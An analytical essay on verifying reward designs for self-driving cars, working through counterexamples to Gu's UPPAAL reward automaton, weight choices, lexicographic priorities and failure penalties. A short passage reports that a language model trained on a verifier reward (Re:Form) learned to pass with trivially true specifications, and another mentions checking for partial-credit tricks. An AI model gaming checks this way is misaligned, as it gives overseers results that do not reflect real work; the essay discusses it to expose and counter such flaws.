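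Q_f requires the automaton to be in S3 whenever the car is safe but not making progress. Gu explains this as a penalty when the distance to the goal increases. The printed formula is broader because it counts progress only when the distance decreases. It therefore also penalizes a car that waits at a safe distance behind a delivery van, even though the car is not moving away from its goal.

Q_g requires S2 whenever the car is safe and making progress but the ride is uncomfortable. The ride counts as comfortable while acceleration and turning speed are below set fractions of their maximum, such as 80 per cent. The printed formula compares signed values, so it would classify an emergency stop as comfortable, because hard braking is a large negative acceleration and therefore below the threshold. It would also classify a sharp turn as comfortable in whichever direction has negative values. Gu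 may have left out the absolute values for brevity. But if the model contains the same formula, Q_g will not reveal the problem, because the query uses the same faulty definition of comfort to determine what the automaton should do.

None of the three queries requires the automaton to be in S1 when safety, progress and comfort are all satisfied, so an automaton that sometimes applied the comfort penalty even then could pass all three. A designer could rule this out by adding the query `A[] (safe && prog && comf) imply RA.S1`, where RA is the reward automaton.

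### Following Q_h to a counterexample

The remaining query concerns the size of the totals:

`A[] RA.S4 imply w1·iSa + w2·iCo + w3·iPr ≤ 0`

The query holds if the weighted sum of the three totals is zero or less in every reachable state where the automaton is in S4. Gu says the purpose is to make sure that other rewards cannot compensate for the loss of safety when unsafe behaviour occurs. The query uses iSa, iCo and iPr, which are integer copies of the safety, comfort and progress totals, because UPPAAL's exhaustive search leaves out the continuously changing totals.

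Gu reports no separate result for this query, but we can calculate one from the rates in the diagram. Suppose all totals start at 0 and the car drives normally for 10 time units before it comes too close to another vehicle. The weights are again 10, 1 and 5.

| Moment | Safety | Comfort | Progress | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Entering S4 after 10 units | 10 | 10 | 10 | 160 |
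| 10 units after entering | 0 | 10 | 10 | 60 |
| 16 units after entering | −6 | 10 | 10 | 0 |

The sum is 160 when the automaton enters S4, but Q_h requires it to be at most 0, so the query fails immediately. The counterexample is a car that drives well for a while and then gets too close to something. The car would have to stay in danger for another 16 time units before the sum fell to zero.

Different weights do not help. After t units of normal driving, all three totals equal t. If the car then spends s units in S4, the sum is

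w₁(t − s) + w₂t + w₃t

and it reaches zero when

s = t·(1 + (w₂ + w₃)/w₁)

With weights of 10, 1 and 5, s is 1.6t, and with equal weights it is 3t. Raising the safety weight from 10 to 1,000 lowers s to 1.006t, but no positive weights can make it t or less. The safety total grows during normal driving, so a larger safety weight also multiplies the safety reward that the car has already accumulated.

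The failure depends on the assumptions that the totals start at zero, that the integer copies contain everything earned since the start, and that the car can drive normally for a while before it enters S4. Gu says the queries in this group helped choose weights for the left turn, so the working model may differ from the printed one on at least one of these assumptions. For example, Gu may have checked Q_h under the safety shield, which in the final settings kept the car out of the unsafe range in all 100 simulations. If the automaton can never enter S4, Q_h is true whatever the weights are. The designer can rule out this case by first checking `E<> RA.S4`, which is true only if some run reaches S4.

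### Changing the structure

Since no positive weights make Q_h hold in the counterexample, a repair has to change how the totals are calculated. One option is to subtract a penalty P from the safety total as soon as the automaton enters S4. P has to cancel all the reward the car could have accumulated by then, so it must be at least 1.6 times the duration of the longest possible run. For runs of up to 60 time units, P must be at least 96.

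Another option is to reset all three totals to zero on entering S4. The sum then falls below zero as soon as any time passes, so Q_h holds. But the penalty for an unsafe manoeuvre would depend on when it happens, ranging from almost nothing at the start of a run to nearly all of the run's reward just before the goal. A car with a negative sum would even gain from the reset, unless the rule applied only to positive sums.

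The designer could also change the query instead of the reward, so that the totals count only what the car has earned since entering S4. Comfort and progress stay at zero there and safety falls, so the sum is −w₁s and the query holds for all positive weights. This may be closer to Gu's intention, because Gu explains the design by saying that no reward should increase once an unsafe situation occurs. But this query would not help the designer choose weights, because every positive choice passes.

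None of these versions tests directly for an order break, which involves comparing two runs. Q_h checks one run at a time. It fails for a car that drives normally for 10 units and then spends 2 in danger. But the reward correctly ranks this run below 12 units of normal driving, since the first earns 140 and the second earns 192.

The opposite can happen with the delivery van. Suppose a car starts behind the van and can either wait in S3 for 30 time units or squeeze past, spending 3 units in S4 and the other 27 driving normally. Waiting earns 30 × 6 = 180. Squeezing past earns 27 × 16 − 3 × 10 = 402. The sum is never positive while this car is in S4, so the run satisfies Q_h even though it earns more than the safer one. Here the weights do matter, because a safety weight above 47, with the other two unchanged, would make waiting earn more.

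To find such pairs, the designer could put two copies of the car into one model, give them the same traffic, and count each copy's time in danger. The query would be

`A[] (finished && unsafe1 < unsafe2) imply total1 > total2`

A counterexample would be a pair of drives in which the less safe one earns at least as much reward, much like the pairs that designers compare by hand. This query treats priority as strict, or lexicographic, so a designer who would accept some trade-offs would have to write them into the condition. Comparing two drives also makes the search much larger, since if one car has a million possible states, two can have up to a trillion.

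### A collision that raises the total

A similar calculation casts doubt on another detail of the automaton. S4 has an extra transition back to itself for collisions. According to Gu's text, this transition divides the safety total by a large value such as 100, but in Gu's diagram it appears to subtract 100, which can have the opposite effect.

| Safety total before the collision | After dividing by 100 | After subtracting 100 |
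|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.5 | −50 |
| 0 | 0 | −100 |
| −50 | −0.5 | −150 |

Dividing the safety total after a collision penalizes the car only if the total is positive. Division leaves a total of zero unchanged and raises a negative one. The total becomes negative once a car has spent more time too close to obstacles than at a safe distance. Suppose a car drives normally for 10 units and then waits 60 units behind a broken-down van, slightly closer than the designer considers safe. Its safety total is now −50. If it drives into the van, division raises the total to −0.5, which adds 495 points to the reward at a weight of 10. This gives the car an incentive to crash, just as a penalty for waiting would if crashing ended the penalty.

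Subtraction avoids this problem because it always lowers the total by the same amount. It also better fits the recommendation Gu follows, from the 2024 review by Abouelazm and colleagues, to combine a one-off collision penalty with a continuous penalty for dangerous driving. "Divided" is therefore probably a slip. If the designer stores the safety total from just before a collision, a query can test whether the new total is always lower. With division, the car behind the broken-down van would be a counterexample.

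Gu notes that the collision transition is unnecessary if a safety shield already rules out collisions, so the mistake might never show up in training. The model file Gu published with the experiments should show which rule the automaton uses, how the totals start, and whether anything resets them.

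## A left turn at an intersection: weights chosen with queries

Gu used the reward automaton and its queries to choose weights for a simulated left turn. The scenario comes from CommonRoad, an open-source toolset for testing self-driving cars. *CommonUppRoad* (Gu, Tan and colleagues, 2024) describes a program that converts CommonRoad scenarios into UPPAAL models. The paper reports that almost 4,000 scenarios come from real driving. Gu writes the collision distance as TD and the unsafe distance as 3·TD.

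### Four ways to train the same turn

The car learned by Q-learning, which estimates how much reward will follow each action in each situation. In *Teaching Stratego to Play Ball*, Jaeger, Jensen and colleagues (2019) explain how UPPAAL does this when positions and speeds vary continuously. The program starts with one region covering every state and splits it where the sample runs suggest the estimates should differ. Their update rule has no discount factor, so γ is 1 and late rewards count in full.

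Gu trained the car on two rewards, each with and without a safety shield. One was the automaton's reward, the plain sum of its safety, progress and comfort totals with equal weights. The other was the weighted sum introduced earlier:

R = 10·safe + (5 + 100·goal)·prog + comf

| Reward | Time to compute the shield | Learning time | Episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automaton, with shield | 34.8 s | 15.1 s | 20 |
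| Function, with shield | 34.8 s | 16.0 s | 20 |
| Automaton alone | None | 15.1 s | 20 |
| Function alone | None | 310.8 s | 500 |

With a shield, the choice of reward made almost no difference to the learning time. Without one, learning with the function took about 21 times as long as learning with the automaton. Gu attributes this to the search being unrestricted and the function guiding it less efficiently than the automaton does.

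The whole gap comes from the number of episodes, since a single episode was slightly faster with the function (0.62 seconds versus 0.76). UPPAAL's user sets that number, and Gu does not explain why he chose 20 and 500. In the earlier experiments, Gu and colleagues trained a car, verified the result, and added episodes whenever verification failed. They reported only the time for the last, successful round. If Gu followed the same procedure here, the 310.8 seconds exclude any failed rounds.

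The two shielded runs provide little evidence about the safety weight. If the shield kept the car out of the unsafe range during training, as it did in 100 simulations, the safety term was 10 at every step whatever the car did, so the car could not have learned from it to keep its distance.

### What the queries caught

Gu chose the function's weights by watching the automaton and running the queries on it. The queries exposed weights that broke the priority order, for example because the accumulated rewards for progress exceeded the punishment for unsafe situations. Each query took under 20 seconds, so at least 15 could run in the time needed to train once on the function alone. With the shield already computed, training takes only 16 seconds, and a query may be no faster. The query's advantage is then its coverage of every run of the model, whereas training uses only 20 runs.

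The paper does not include the rejected weights or the counterexamples. Gu claims that choosing the weights would have taken much longer without the automaton, but did not measure the time saved.

Gu's queries checked the automaton's totals, but the car trained on a reward function that uses the same weights and penalizes danger much less. With weights of 10, 5 and 1, a time unit in danger is worth 26 less than one of normal driving in the automaton's weighted sum. Under the reward function, an unsafe step that makes progress still earns 6, only 10 less than a safe one. The function also gives a bonus of 100 for arriving, which the automaton lacks. Weights that pass a query about the automaton may therefore fail in the reward function.

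### The chosen function over a whole run

Gu reports no run totals for the function, but they are easy to work out. Suppose the learner adds up R over T steps, each variable is scored 0 or 1, and the ride is always comfortable.

At a single step before arrival, the order is right: standing still at a safe distance earns 11, and making progress in an unsafe state earns 6. Over the whole run, the standing car earns 11T. A car that makes progress at every step, arrives on the last one and spends u steps in unsafe states earns

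16T − 10u + 100

The drive has the higher return when 16T − 10u + 100 > 11T, which simplifies to

u < 10 + T/2

| Steps in the run (T) | Return for standing safely | Return for a drive with no unsafe steps | Most unsafe steps at which driving still wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 110 | 260 | 10 (all of them) |
| 20 | 220 | 420 | 19 |
| 40 | 440 | 740 | 29 |
| 100 | 1,100 | 1,700 | 59 |

In a run of 20 steps, the car can spend 19 too close to other vehicles and still earn more reward than by standing still (230 against 220). The safety weight would have to be above 200, instead of 10, for a single unsafe step to make standing still the better choice.

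Few designers want a car that never moves, so comparing two drives that both arrive is a fairer test of the function. Suppose one car waits for a gap and the other cuts in, and each then stands in the goal area until time runs out. Both make the same number of steps of progress and collect the bonus, but the car that cuts in earns 10 less for every unsafe step, so the function correctly ranks it lower. The function ranks the unsafe drive higher when waiting for a gap would mean not arriving in time.

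The automaton's reward has the same weakness in a milder form. With equal weights, its sum rises by 3 per time unit in normal driving, rises by 1 while the car waits, and falls by 1 in danger. A drive of T units with u of them in danger scores 3(T − u) − u = 3T − 4u, and waiting scores T, so the drive scores higher whenever u is below T/2. Over 20 time units, the car can be in danger for 9 whole units and still score higher than if it had waited.

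In the shielded training, a run ended as soon as the car reached the goal, so under a summed reward the car would stop earning at that point. A car 10 steps from the goal would earn 260 by setting off at once and 480 by first standing still for 20 steps. The shield prevents collisions but doesn't remove this incentive to delay.

### Does UPPAAL add the rewards up?

The totals for the function assume that UPPAAL sums R over the run. This is uncertain because the training query has the form `maxE(R)`, which could mean either the expected sum of R over the run or the expected value of R at the end.

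Gu writes that scores accumulate during exploration, which suggests a sum. UPPAAL's description of learning queries mentions only an expression, evaluated within a time limit or when a goal condition becomes true. UPPAAL's *Syntax of Strategy Queries* refers to the expected value of the expression and doesn't mention a sum. *SOS* (2019) allows "any run-based expression", which may or may not be a sum.

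The worked examples are more informative because they compute the total inside the model, which they would not need to do if the query summed values over time. In UPPAAL's cruise-control example, a variable D grows at a rate equal to the distance from the car in front, and the query minimises D after 100 seconds. *Uppaal Stratego* (David, Jensen and colleagues) models people who share a newspaper, using a stopwatch that runs only while a person waits for a section.

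Jaeger and colleagues define the cost of a run as a sum of step costs, but in their example, the cost of a step is the amount by which a cost variable grows during it. These increases add up to the variable's final value minus its starting value, by the same cancellation that makes rewards for net distance add up to the distance covered. On balance, UPPAAL seems more likely to use the final value.

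The automaton's reward fits the final-value reading because its totals already accumulate over the run. If UPPAAL summed the expression instead, it would add up running totals, so a reward earned early would count many more times than one earned late. The function depends only on the current state, so under the final-value reading only its value at the last moment would count.

| Last moment of the run | R |
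|---|---|
| Standing at a safe distance, anywhere | 11 |
| Moving safely towards the goal | 16 |
| Reaching the goal in an unsafe state | 106 |
| Reaching the goal safely | 116 |

Earlier danger would then carry no penalty. A car that spent 19 steps too close to traffic and reached the goal safely on the twentieth would get 116, the same as a car that kept its distance throughout. The limit of 10 + T/2 would disappear, and the safety weight would affect only how the car finishes.

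This reading might also explain the 500 episodes. Without a shield, Gu's training query runs until the time limit. A car that arrives early and stops in the goal area no longer makes progress, so its final R would be 11, no more than that of a car that never set off. With a shield, the run ends on arrival, when R is 116, so the learner gets a clear signal. Learning did succeed in 20 episodes with the shield, but that could also be because the shield leaves fewer actions to choose from. If the final-value reading is right, the comparison without a shield is mostly between a reward that accumulates and one that doesn't, and it provides little evidence about the merits of automata.

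If UPPAAL uses the final value, a designer who wants the sum can add a model variable that grows at the rate R and have UPPAAL maximise it. Under the other reading, UPPAAL would sum that variable again, so the designer first has to find out which reading is right.

### One intersection and one author

The experiment covers one scenario, and Gu reports one learning time for each combination, without saying how much it varies between training runs. The same person wrote the automaton, the queries and the function. Because the automaton informed the function's weights, the function is not an independent comparison. Someone who had never seen the automaton might have started with worse weights and needed even longer.

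The experiment cannot show that queries save time or lead to better weights, because nobody in it chose weights without the queries. Muslimani and colleagues' study of 11 practitioners is closer to the test needed, since only some participants saw the alignment score. Gu's case supports only the more modest claim that a model checker can answer questions about accumulated reward within seconds for one simulated intersection, and that the answers led a designer to reject some weights before training.

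After such short training, the cars also may not have found the behaviour that their rewards favour. On UPPAAL's forum, samaye ismael (2023), in *Sub-optimal Solutions in Uppaal-Stratego compared with Solutions Identified by Simulation*, asked why 100 random simulations had produced better values than the supposed optimum. Marius Mikučionis, one of the tool's developers, replied that learning is not guaranteed to find the best solution, and that two options at each of ten decisions already give 1,024 cases to visit. Twenty episodes could cover at most 20 of them, so a car may drive well after 20 episodes because it hasn't yet found the loophole.

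### Where the method stops working

Exhaustive search becomes slow as the traffic gets more complicated. Gu and colleagues tried their first version on ten scenarios, with runs of at most ten time units and starting points close to the goals. Computing a safe strategy took between 0.05 and 29 seconds, and the slowest scenario was the one with two moving vehicles that stayed near the car. For longer runs, they suggest splitting the drive into parts and planning each part separately. That is harder for a reward query, because the reward for progress in one part can offset a penalty in the next. The planner would have to consider every reward total the car could have at the start of each part.

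The model also simplifies how a car moves. In the first version, the car could turn at only two speeds. The newer version allows much finer steps, but still not a continuous range. Gu explains that this limitation goes beyond UPPAAL. For models that mix discrete decisions with continuous motion, whether the system can reach a given state is undecidable in general, meaning that no program can answer the question correctly for every model.

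Coarse measurements can make a proof misleading. Gu demonstrated this by cutting the stored numbers from four decimal places to one and having the car read its sensors only every two time units. In two of the three settings tested, the shielded car came within 3·TD of an obstacle in some of 100 simulations. In the third it never did, and Gu used that setting for training. The test is indirect because the shield forbids only collisions and leaving the road, and a car can come within 3·TD of an obstacle without doing either. The 100 simulations could also have missed a rare violation.

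Even with a perfect model, the search answers only the questions that the designer thinks of. None of Gu's four example queries for the automaton mentions the bonus for arriving or compares a drive with standing still. To test the function itself, a designer could store the running sum of R, count the unsafe steps and check

`A[] (finished && unsafe >= 1) imply total <= 11*T`

This property holds if no finished run with an unsafe step earns more than standing safely. With Gu's weights and T = 20, any run that makes steady progress and arrives after 1 to 19 unsafe steps would be a counterexample.

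Learners can exploit weak questions too. *Re:Form* (2025) trained a language model to write formal specifications for programs, rewarding each specification that an automatic verifier could confirm. The model learned to write specifications that passed because they were trivially true, but that described almost nothing about the program. Similarly, a query about an unsafe state is trivially true of any car that can never enter that state. *Re:Form* added another reward term to counter this.

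### Formal checks of rewards since Gu's paper

Some recent work instead uses a formal tool to compute the reward. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) trains a language model on scores from the verifier of Dafny, a programming language with built-in proof checking. The average score on validation problems rose from 0.022 to 0.581, then slipped to 0.539 by the end of training. Even when a verifier is sound, the way a reward combines the verifier's results still needs checking. This reward gives credit in stages, so the study also examines whether higher scores reflect successful proofs or tricks for collecting partial credit.

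*From Axioms to Algorithms* (2025) is closer to checking a reward function. It uses Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, to set out a framework for certifying reward models learned from people's preferences. The certificate covers the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, a standard set of conditions for consistent choices between gambles. It would not catch an order break, because a designer who ranks runs by the expected value of a weighted sum satisfies the axioms whatever the weights are, even if they favour 19 unsafe steps over standing still.

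Others have extended the tools that Gu combined. *About Time* (2025) adds clocks to reward machines, so that rewards can depend on how long something takes. A designer could use a clock to make the penalty grow with the time spent too close to an obstacle, but the clock does not show whether the penalty is large enough. *Safety Verification and Optimization in Industrial Drive Systems* (2025) applies UPPAAL's combination of verification and Q-learning to industrial drives. Another open problem Gu names is how a reward automaton should treat a car that breaks a minor rule to meet an important objective. A query that forbids every such exception would reject behaviour the designer wants, so before writing the query, the designer has to decide which exceptions to allow.

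## Whether any fixed weights can keep the order

A verification query can reject a set of weights, but it doesn't show whether a better set exists. If chance plays no part and runs have a limited length, a better set usually does exist. How large its safety weight must be depends on B, the largest possible difference between two runs' lower-priority totals, and δ, the smallest nonzero difference in safety between two runs.

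### When a large enough weight exists

Suppose run X is safer than run Y. Let S be a run's safety total, L its total on all lower-priority objectives, and w the weight on safety. Then

S(X) − S(Y) ≥ δ

L(X) − L(Y) ≥ −B

G(X) − G(Y) = w[S(X) − S(Y)] + [L(X) − L(Y)] ≥ wδ − B

so the safer run has the higher return whenever w > B/δ.

The patient and prompt drives at the left turn lasted 60 steps, and the car could cover at most 2 metres per step, so B is 120 metres. Safety is a count of unsafe steps, so δ is 1. If the penalty for an unsafe step is more than 120 metres, no extra distance can make up for one. A penalty of just over 20 metres was enough to keep the order for those two drives, but it isn't enough for every pair.

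With more objectives, the designer sets the weights in order, starting with the least important. Suppose a run lasts 20 steps and scores safety, progress and comfort as 0 or 1 at each. Comfort gets a weight of 1. Its total can vary by 20, so progress needs a weight above 20, say 21. Progress and comfort together can then vary by 21 × 20 + 20 = 440, so safety needs a weight above 440, say 441. The return works like a three-digit number in base 21, in which no change to the last two digits can make up for a change to the first. The weights grow quickly with more steps and objectives. With 100 steps and eight objectives, as many as Knox and colleagues list, the largest weight is 101⁷, or about 107 trillion.

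The proof fails if δ is zero or the learner adds up safety differently from the designer. If safety is a distance in metres, two drives can differ by an arbitrarily small amount, so the designer has to round the measurement to get a usable δ. Discounting causes a worse problem. At γ = 0.95, one unsafe step at the start counts as 1, while two unsafe steps 60 steps later together count as only 0.09. A designer who counts unsafe steps prefers the first run, but the second has the better discounted safety total, and a larger safety weight increases its advantage.

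### Chance and the continuity axiom

On a real road, the learner compares average returns, and two policies may differ in safety by only a very small probability. Suppose an unsafe step carries a penalty of a million points and a shortcut gains 40. The shortcut has the higher weighted sum if its chance of causing an unsafe step is below one in 25,000. If the designer raises the penalty to a billion, the same happens when the chance is below one in 25 million. Because probabilities can be arbitrarily small, δ has no lower limit above zero, and no finite weight ranks every pair of policies lexicographically.

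This limit applies to any reward that reduces a gamble to one expected value. In 1947 von Neumann and Morgenstern showed that a person's choices between gambles maximise the expected value of some number exactly when the choices satisfy four axioms. Three of these require that the person can compare any two gambles, that a person who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C, and that mixing both gambles with the same third one does not reverse a preference. The fourth, the *continuity axiom*, requires that if A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.

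Suppose a passenger can arrive a minute late for certain, or gamble on arriving on time at some risk of a fatal crash. Continuity requires some probability of a crash, perhaps one in a trillion, at which the passenger is indifferent between the two. Someone with a strict safety priority would reject the gamble however small that probability was. Hausner showed in 1954 that without continuity, the other three axioms still allow numerical scores, but an outcome may need a list of numbers. The person compares these lists lexicographically, using each later number only to break ties in the earlier ones.

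Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, apply Hausner's result to decision processes with many steps. They add an axiom called Safety First, under which a gamble with any chance of the unsafe outcome is worse than every gamble without one. They prove that two numbers are then enough to rank gambles, with the second number used only to break ties in the first. A safe outcome scores (0, u), where u is its ordinary utility, and the unsafe outcome scores (−1, 0). A gamble with a 0.1 per cent chance of the unsafe outcome and otherwise a utility of 100 scores (−0.001, 99.9). It ranks below a guaranteed safe outcome with a utility of 1, which scores (0, 1).

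An unsafe event cancels all the reward from earlier in the run, so the car cannot make up for danger with reward it has already collected. But this simple version treats all unsafe outcomes as equally bad. If any collision counts as unsafe, a car that can no longer avoid one has no reason to brake. To distinguish a bump from a fatal crash, the designer would need more numbers in the list.

Even without chance, a single number may not be able to represent the order. *Lexicographic Descent* (Penlington, Zanardi and colleagues, 2024) notes this for two continuous quantities. Suppose that at each possible level of safety there are two drives, one of which makes more progress. A score that respects the order must leave a gap between the two, and the gaps for different safety levels can't overlap. Each gap therefore contains a different fraction, so there can't be more gaps than fractions. But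 a continuous scale has more levels than there are fractions, so no score can respect the order, whether or not it is a weighted sum.

These results concern the ranking of all possible policies, but a learner only has to find the best one. If the states, actions and length of a run are all finite, there are finitely many deterministic policies, and one of them always has the highest expected return. δ can be the smallest non-zero difference in expected safety between any two of these policies. A safety weight above B/δ then makes an ideal learner choose the safest policy and, among equally safe ones, the one that does best on the other objectives.

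Shakerinava and colleagues accept that a single-number reward may suffice when the environment is known and fixed. Nangue Tasse and colleagues, for example, derive a penalty that minimises the chance of reaching an unsafe state in a given environment. They also show how the learner can estimate this penalty during training from its own predictions of future reward. But δ can be minute and depends on the traffic, so a weight large enough for one intersection may be too small for another.

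### Whether anyone wants a strict priority

A car with a strict safety priority might never leave the garage. Suppose the safest possible trip has a one in ten million chance of a crash and staying parked has none. Under Safety First, staying parked then ranks higher, whether the trip is to buy groceries or to take somebody to hospital. If staying parked also carries a tiny risk, the choice depends on a difference in the eighth or ninth decimal place, and progress would hardly ever affect it.

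Few people would buy a car that gave up any amount of progress for the slightest reduction in risk. Shakerinava and colleagues say that lexicographic objectives suit only problems in which the designer cannot trade one objective for another, and that such problems may be less common in practice. Many designers who write "safety first" probably accept some exchange rate between risk and progress. For them a weighted sum has the right form, but they still have to find the rate, and the indifference point is a useful check on it. Other designers want a limit on risk, which weights handle less well.

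A strict priority makes more sense when the car can rule out a failure. In a model of an empty road with a wall at the end, for example, the car can always brake in time, so it can be perfectly safe and still make progress.

### How large a failure penalty has to be

In *Safe Value Functions* (2021), Massiani, Heim and colleagues study this case, assuming that actions have deterministic effects and that failure, such as a crash, ends the run. The *viability kernel* is the set of states from which the system can avoid failure forever. A car going too fast to stop before a wall has already left this set, even though it hasn't hit anything yet. If there is a limit T on how long failure can be postponed after the system leaves the kernel, some finite penalty always makes the best policy safe.

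In slightly simplified notation, a penalty p is sufficient if

p > [r_max(1 − γ^(T+1))/(1 − γ) + (r_max − r_min)/γ − V_min] / γ^T

Here r_max is the largest reward for a step on the way to failure, r_min is the smallest reward for a safe step, and V_min is the lowest return that the best safe policy gets from any safe starting state. The first two terms in the brackets allow for everything the car could gain by driving towards the crash. Subtracting V_min covers the case where safe driving earns the least. Dividing by γ^T offsets the discount on a penalty that arrives T steps later.

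The table gives the result when rewards lie between 0 and 1 and V_min is 0.

| Longest time to failure (steps) | γ = 0.95 | γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 16 | 13 |
| 30 | 79 | 38 |
| 60 | 438 | 86 |
| 100 | 3,537 | 177 |

For a short-sighted learner, the required penalty grows exponentially with the delay. A higher discount factor helps in this table, but it helps much less if safe driving can also earn negative reward. If waiting safely subtracts 1 at every step, V_min is −20 at γ = 0.95 and −100 at γ = 0.99. With a delay of 30 steps, the penalty must then exceed about 177 and 174 respectively, so the higher discount factor loses most of its advantage.

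The required penalty also depends on the other reward terms. Massiani and colleagues simulated a satellite that fails if it crashes or drifts out of radio range. When the reward was 1 for resting at the target height and 0 everywhere else, any penalty above zero was enough. When they rewarded the satellite for being near the target height at any speed, it could collect reward while moving quickly towards failure, and the penalty had to rise to 111. When they instead subtracted reward for high speed and thruster use, safe states became less attractive and the penalty had to be 136.

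For driving, this suggests changing the reward terms before raising the penalty. The required penalty is larger if the car can earn a speed bonus when it is already unable to stop, or if it receives a negative reward for waiting. Massiani and colleagues also recommend penalising the earlier of two linked failures. A penalty given when the car becomes too fast to stop can be much smaller than one given at the collision, because it is discounted less.

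In theory, a penalty above the threshold does no harm however large it is, since the best policy never incurs it. The proof assumes an exact solution and a deterministic environment. Massiani and colleagues describe it as an open question whether a finite penalty still works when a neural network only approximates the expected returns.

### Limits that fixed weights cannot meet

In another example from Massiani and colleagues, the designer tolerates some risk. A risky action earns 1 and then leads to failure, while the safe action earns nothing. The designer permits the risky action 10 per cent of the time, so the best policy chooses it at random with exactly that probability. The learner always takes the risk if the penalty for failure is below 10, and never takes it if the penalty is above 10. At exactly 10, every frequency gives the same return, so the learner has no reason to take the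 risk 10 per cent of the time rather than always.

*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) gives an example without any failures. An agent moves between a central area and two regions that it has to monitor. From the centre it must go to one of the regions, and from a region it can either stay or return to the centre. It has to spend at least a third of its time in each region and otherwise as much time as possible in the centre. Choosing between the available moves with a fair coin achieves this, because the agent then spends a third of its time in each of the three places.

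No fixed weights reliably teach the agent to do so. Suppose each step in the centre earns 1.

| Weights on the two regions | What earns the most | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Both below 1 | Returning to the centre at once | Half the time is left for the regions, which need two-thirds |
| One above 1 and above the other | Staying in that region forever | The agent neglects the other region |
| Both exactly 1 | Everything | The return does not distinguish good policies from bad ones |

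Calvo-Fullana and colleagues instead let the weights change while the agent acts. If the agent has spent too little time in a region, that region's weight rises until the agent goes there.

They argue that the example is not contrived, and they are right that simple tasks can have this problem. But it may often be milder in driving. A car meets thousands of different situations, each with its own balance of risk and gain. As the safety weight rises, the risk is no longer worth taking in one situation after another, so the overall risk falls in many small steps. The designer may not be able to hit the limit exactly but can often get close. They still have to find the right weight, which will change if the traffic changes.

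### Rewards built to preserve a ranking

Some reward designs set the weights with a formula that builds in the priority order. In *Receding Horizon Planning with Rule Hierarchies for Autonomous Vehicles*, Veer, Leung and colleagues (2022) score a planned trajectory by the rules it satisfies. With N rules, satisfying rule i earns a^(N−i+1), where a is slightly more than 2. The reward for each rule is therefore larger than the sum of the rewards for all lower-priority rules.

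Suppose the three rules, in order of priority, are to avoid unsafe states, reach the goal and ride comfortably. With a = 2.01, their constants are 8.12, 4.04 and 2.01.

| Rank | Rules satisfied | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Safety, goal, comfort | 14.17 |
| 2 | Safety, goal | 12.16 |
| 3 | Safety, comfort | 10.13 |
| 4 | Safety | 8.12 |
| 5 | Goal, comfort | 6.05 |
| 6 | Goal | 4.04 |
| 7 | Comfort | 2.01 |
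| 8 | None | 0 |

A trajectory that satisfies only the safety rule ranks above one that satisfies only the other two. A small extra term, based on the margin by which a trajectory satisfies or breaks each rule, separates trajectories of equal rank without changing the order of the ranks.

The guarantee covers whole trajectories, but only up to the planning horizon, which was ten steps in the experiments. It also treats each rule as either satisfied or violated, regardless of how many steps violate it. A rough drive that has one unsafe step and never arrives scores 0, while a comfortable drive that has ten unsafe steps and does arrive scores 6.05. This breaks the order if the designer wants as few unsafe steps as possible. Ranking drives by their number of unsafe steps requires the much larger weights of the base-21 example. If a reinforcement learner received the three constants at every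 step, five more comfortable steps would earn 10.05, enough to make up for one unsafe step.

For computation, Veer and colleagues replace the jump at each rule's threshold with a smooth curve, which weakens the guarantee near the threshold. With the steepness they use in an illustration, a trajectory that satisfies the safety rule by 0.01 on their scale earns only 1.2 more for safety than one that breaks it by 0.01. The comfort rule can be worth 2, so the trajectory that breaks the safety rule can rank higher.

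Leahy and colleagues set each level of penalty by multiplying the one below it by the number of steps the agent may spend on a detour. With a multiplier of 20 and a penalty of 0.1 for an ordinary step, the penalty is 2 for passing through a bad region, 40 for passing through one of the worst regions or ending the run at the wrong goal, and 800 for ending it away from any goal. The penalties are meant to make the agent either enter as few unwanted regions as possible, or avoid certain regions completely and then enter as few of the others as it can. Their proof covers whole paths, provided that the effects of actions are not random and the multiplier is large enough.

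Penlington and colleagues accept that no fixed weights can keep the order. Their method, Lexicographic Descent, minimises a weighted sum of rule violations and shrinks the weights on less important rules towards zero during the optimisation. With weights of 1 and 1/k, for example, a plan that is better by 0.01 on the first rule and worse by 5 on the second ranks higher once k exceeds 500. If the first difference is only 0.001, k has to exceed 5,000. A large enough k ranks any given pair of plans correctly, but no single k works for every pair.

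This guarantee also concerns whole plans rather than steps, and it is weaker for the plan the method returns. Penlington and colleagues prove only that the search approaches points where no small change improves the most important rule, and such a point need not be the best plan even for that rule. In their driving test, the method did better than optimising one rule at a time because the less important rules could guide the search while they still had some weight.

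In *HPRS*, Berducci, Aguilar and colleagues (2025) sort requirements into safety, target and comfort, and multiply terms so that a lower class counts less when a higher one is not satisfied. For example, a car on a racetrack gets little credit for smooth steering while it is heading for the wall. They add these terms using Ng, Harada and Russell's form of reward shaping, in which the contributions cancel over a run. The order therefore applies to the car's state at each moment. For whole runs, they prove only that the shaping does not change which policies are best under the simpler reward it is added to.

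If that simpler reward has the wrong order, shaping will not correct it. The cancellation also means comfort cannot change which policies are best, though it may affect which one a learner finds. In tests on eight simulated robot tasks, the trained policies became more comfortable when comfort agreed with safety and the target, but comfort did not influence them when it conflicted with either.

Abouelazm and colleagues published a driving reward in 2025 without proving that it keeps the order of objectives over a whole run. The reward scales each objective to a range from 0 to 1 and gives successive levels weights of 1, β and β². At a single step, a loss of one full unit on the first level outweighs everything below it only if β + β² is less than 1, so β must be below about 0.62. Even then, gains on lower levels can add up over several steps and outweigh that loss. Driving risk also ranks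 equally with progress in this hierarchy. Only events that end the run (a collision, leaving the road or reaching the goal) override the weighted sum.

The design does not penalise a car for running out of time, which avoids one of the problems that waiting can create. At simulated intersections without traffic lights, it reduced collision rates by 21 per cent on average compared with earlier rewards. Good reward terms can evidently make driving safer even when the weights do not guarantee the order of priority.

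### What very large weights do to learning

A weight that is large enough in theory may prevent the car from learning to drive. Suppose arriving earns 10, a crash loses 1,000 and staying parked earns 0. Driving scores higher than staying parked only if the car arrives on more than 99 per cent of its attempts. A beginner that crashes half the time averages −495, so it learns to stay parked and gets no more practice. It may therefore never become skilled enough to score higher by driving.

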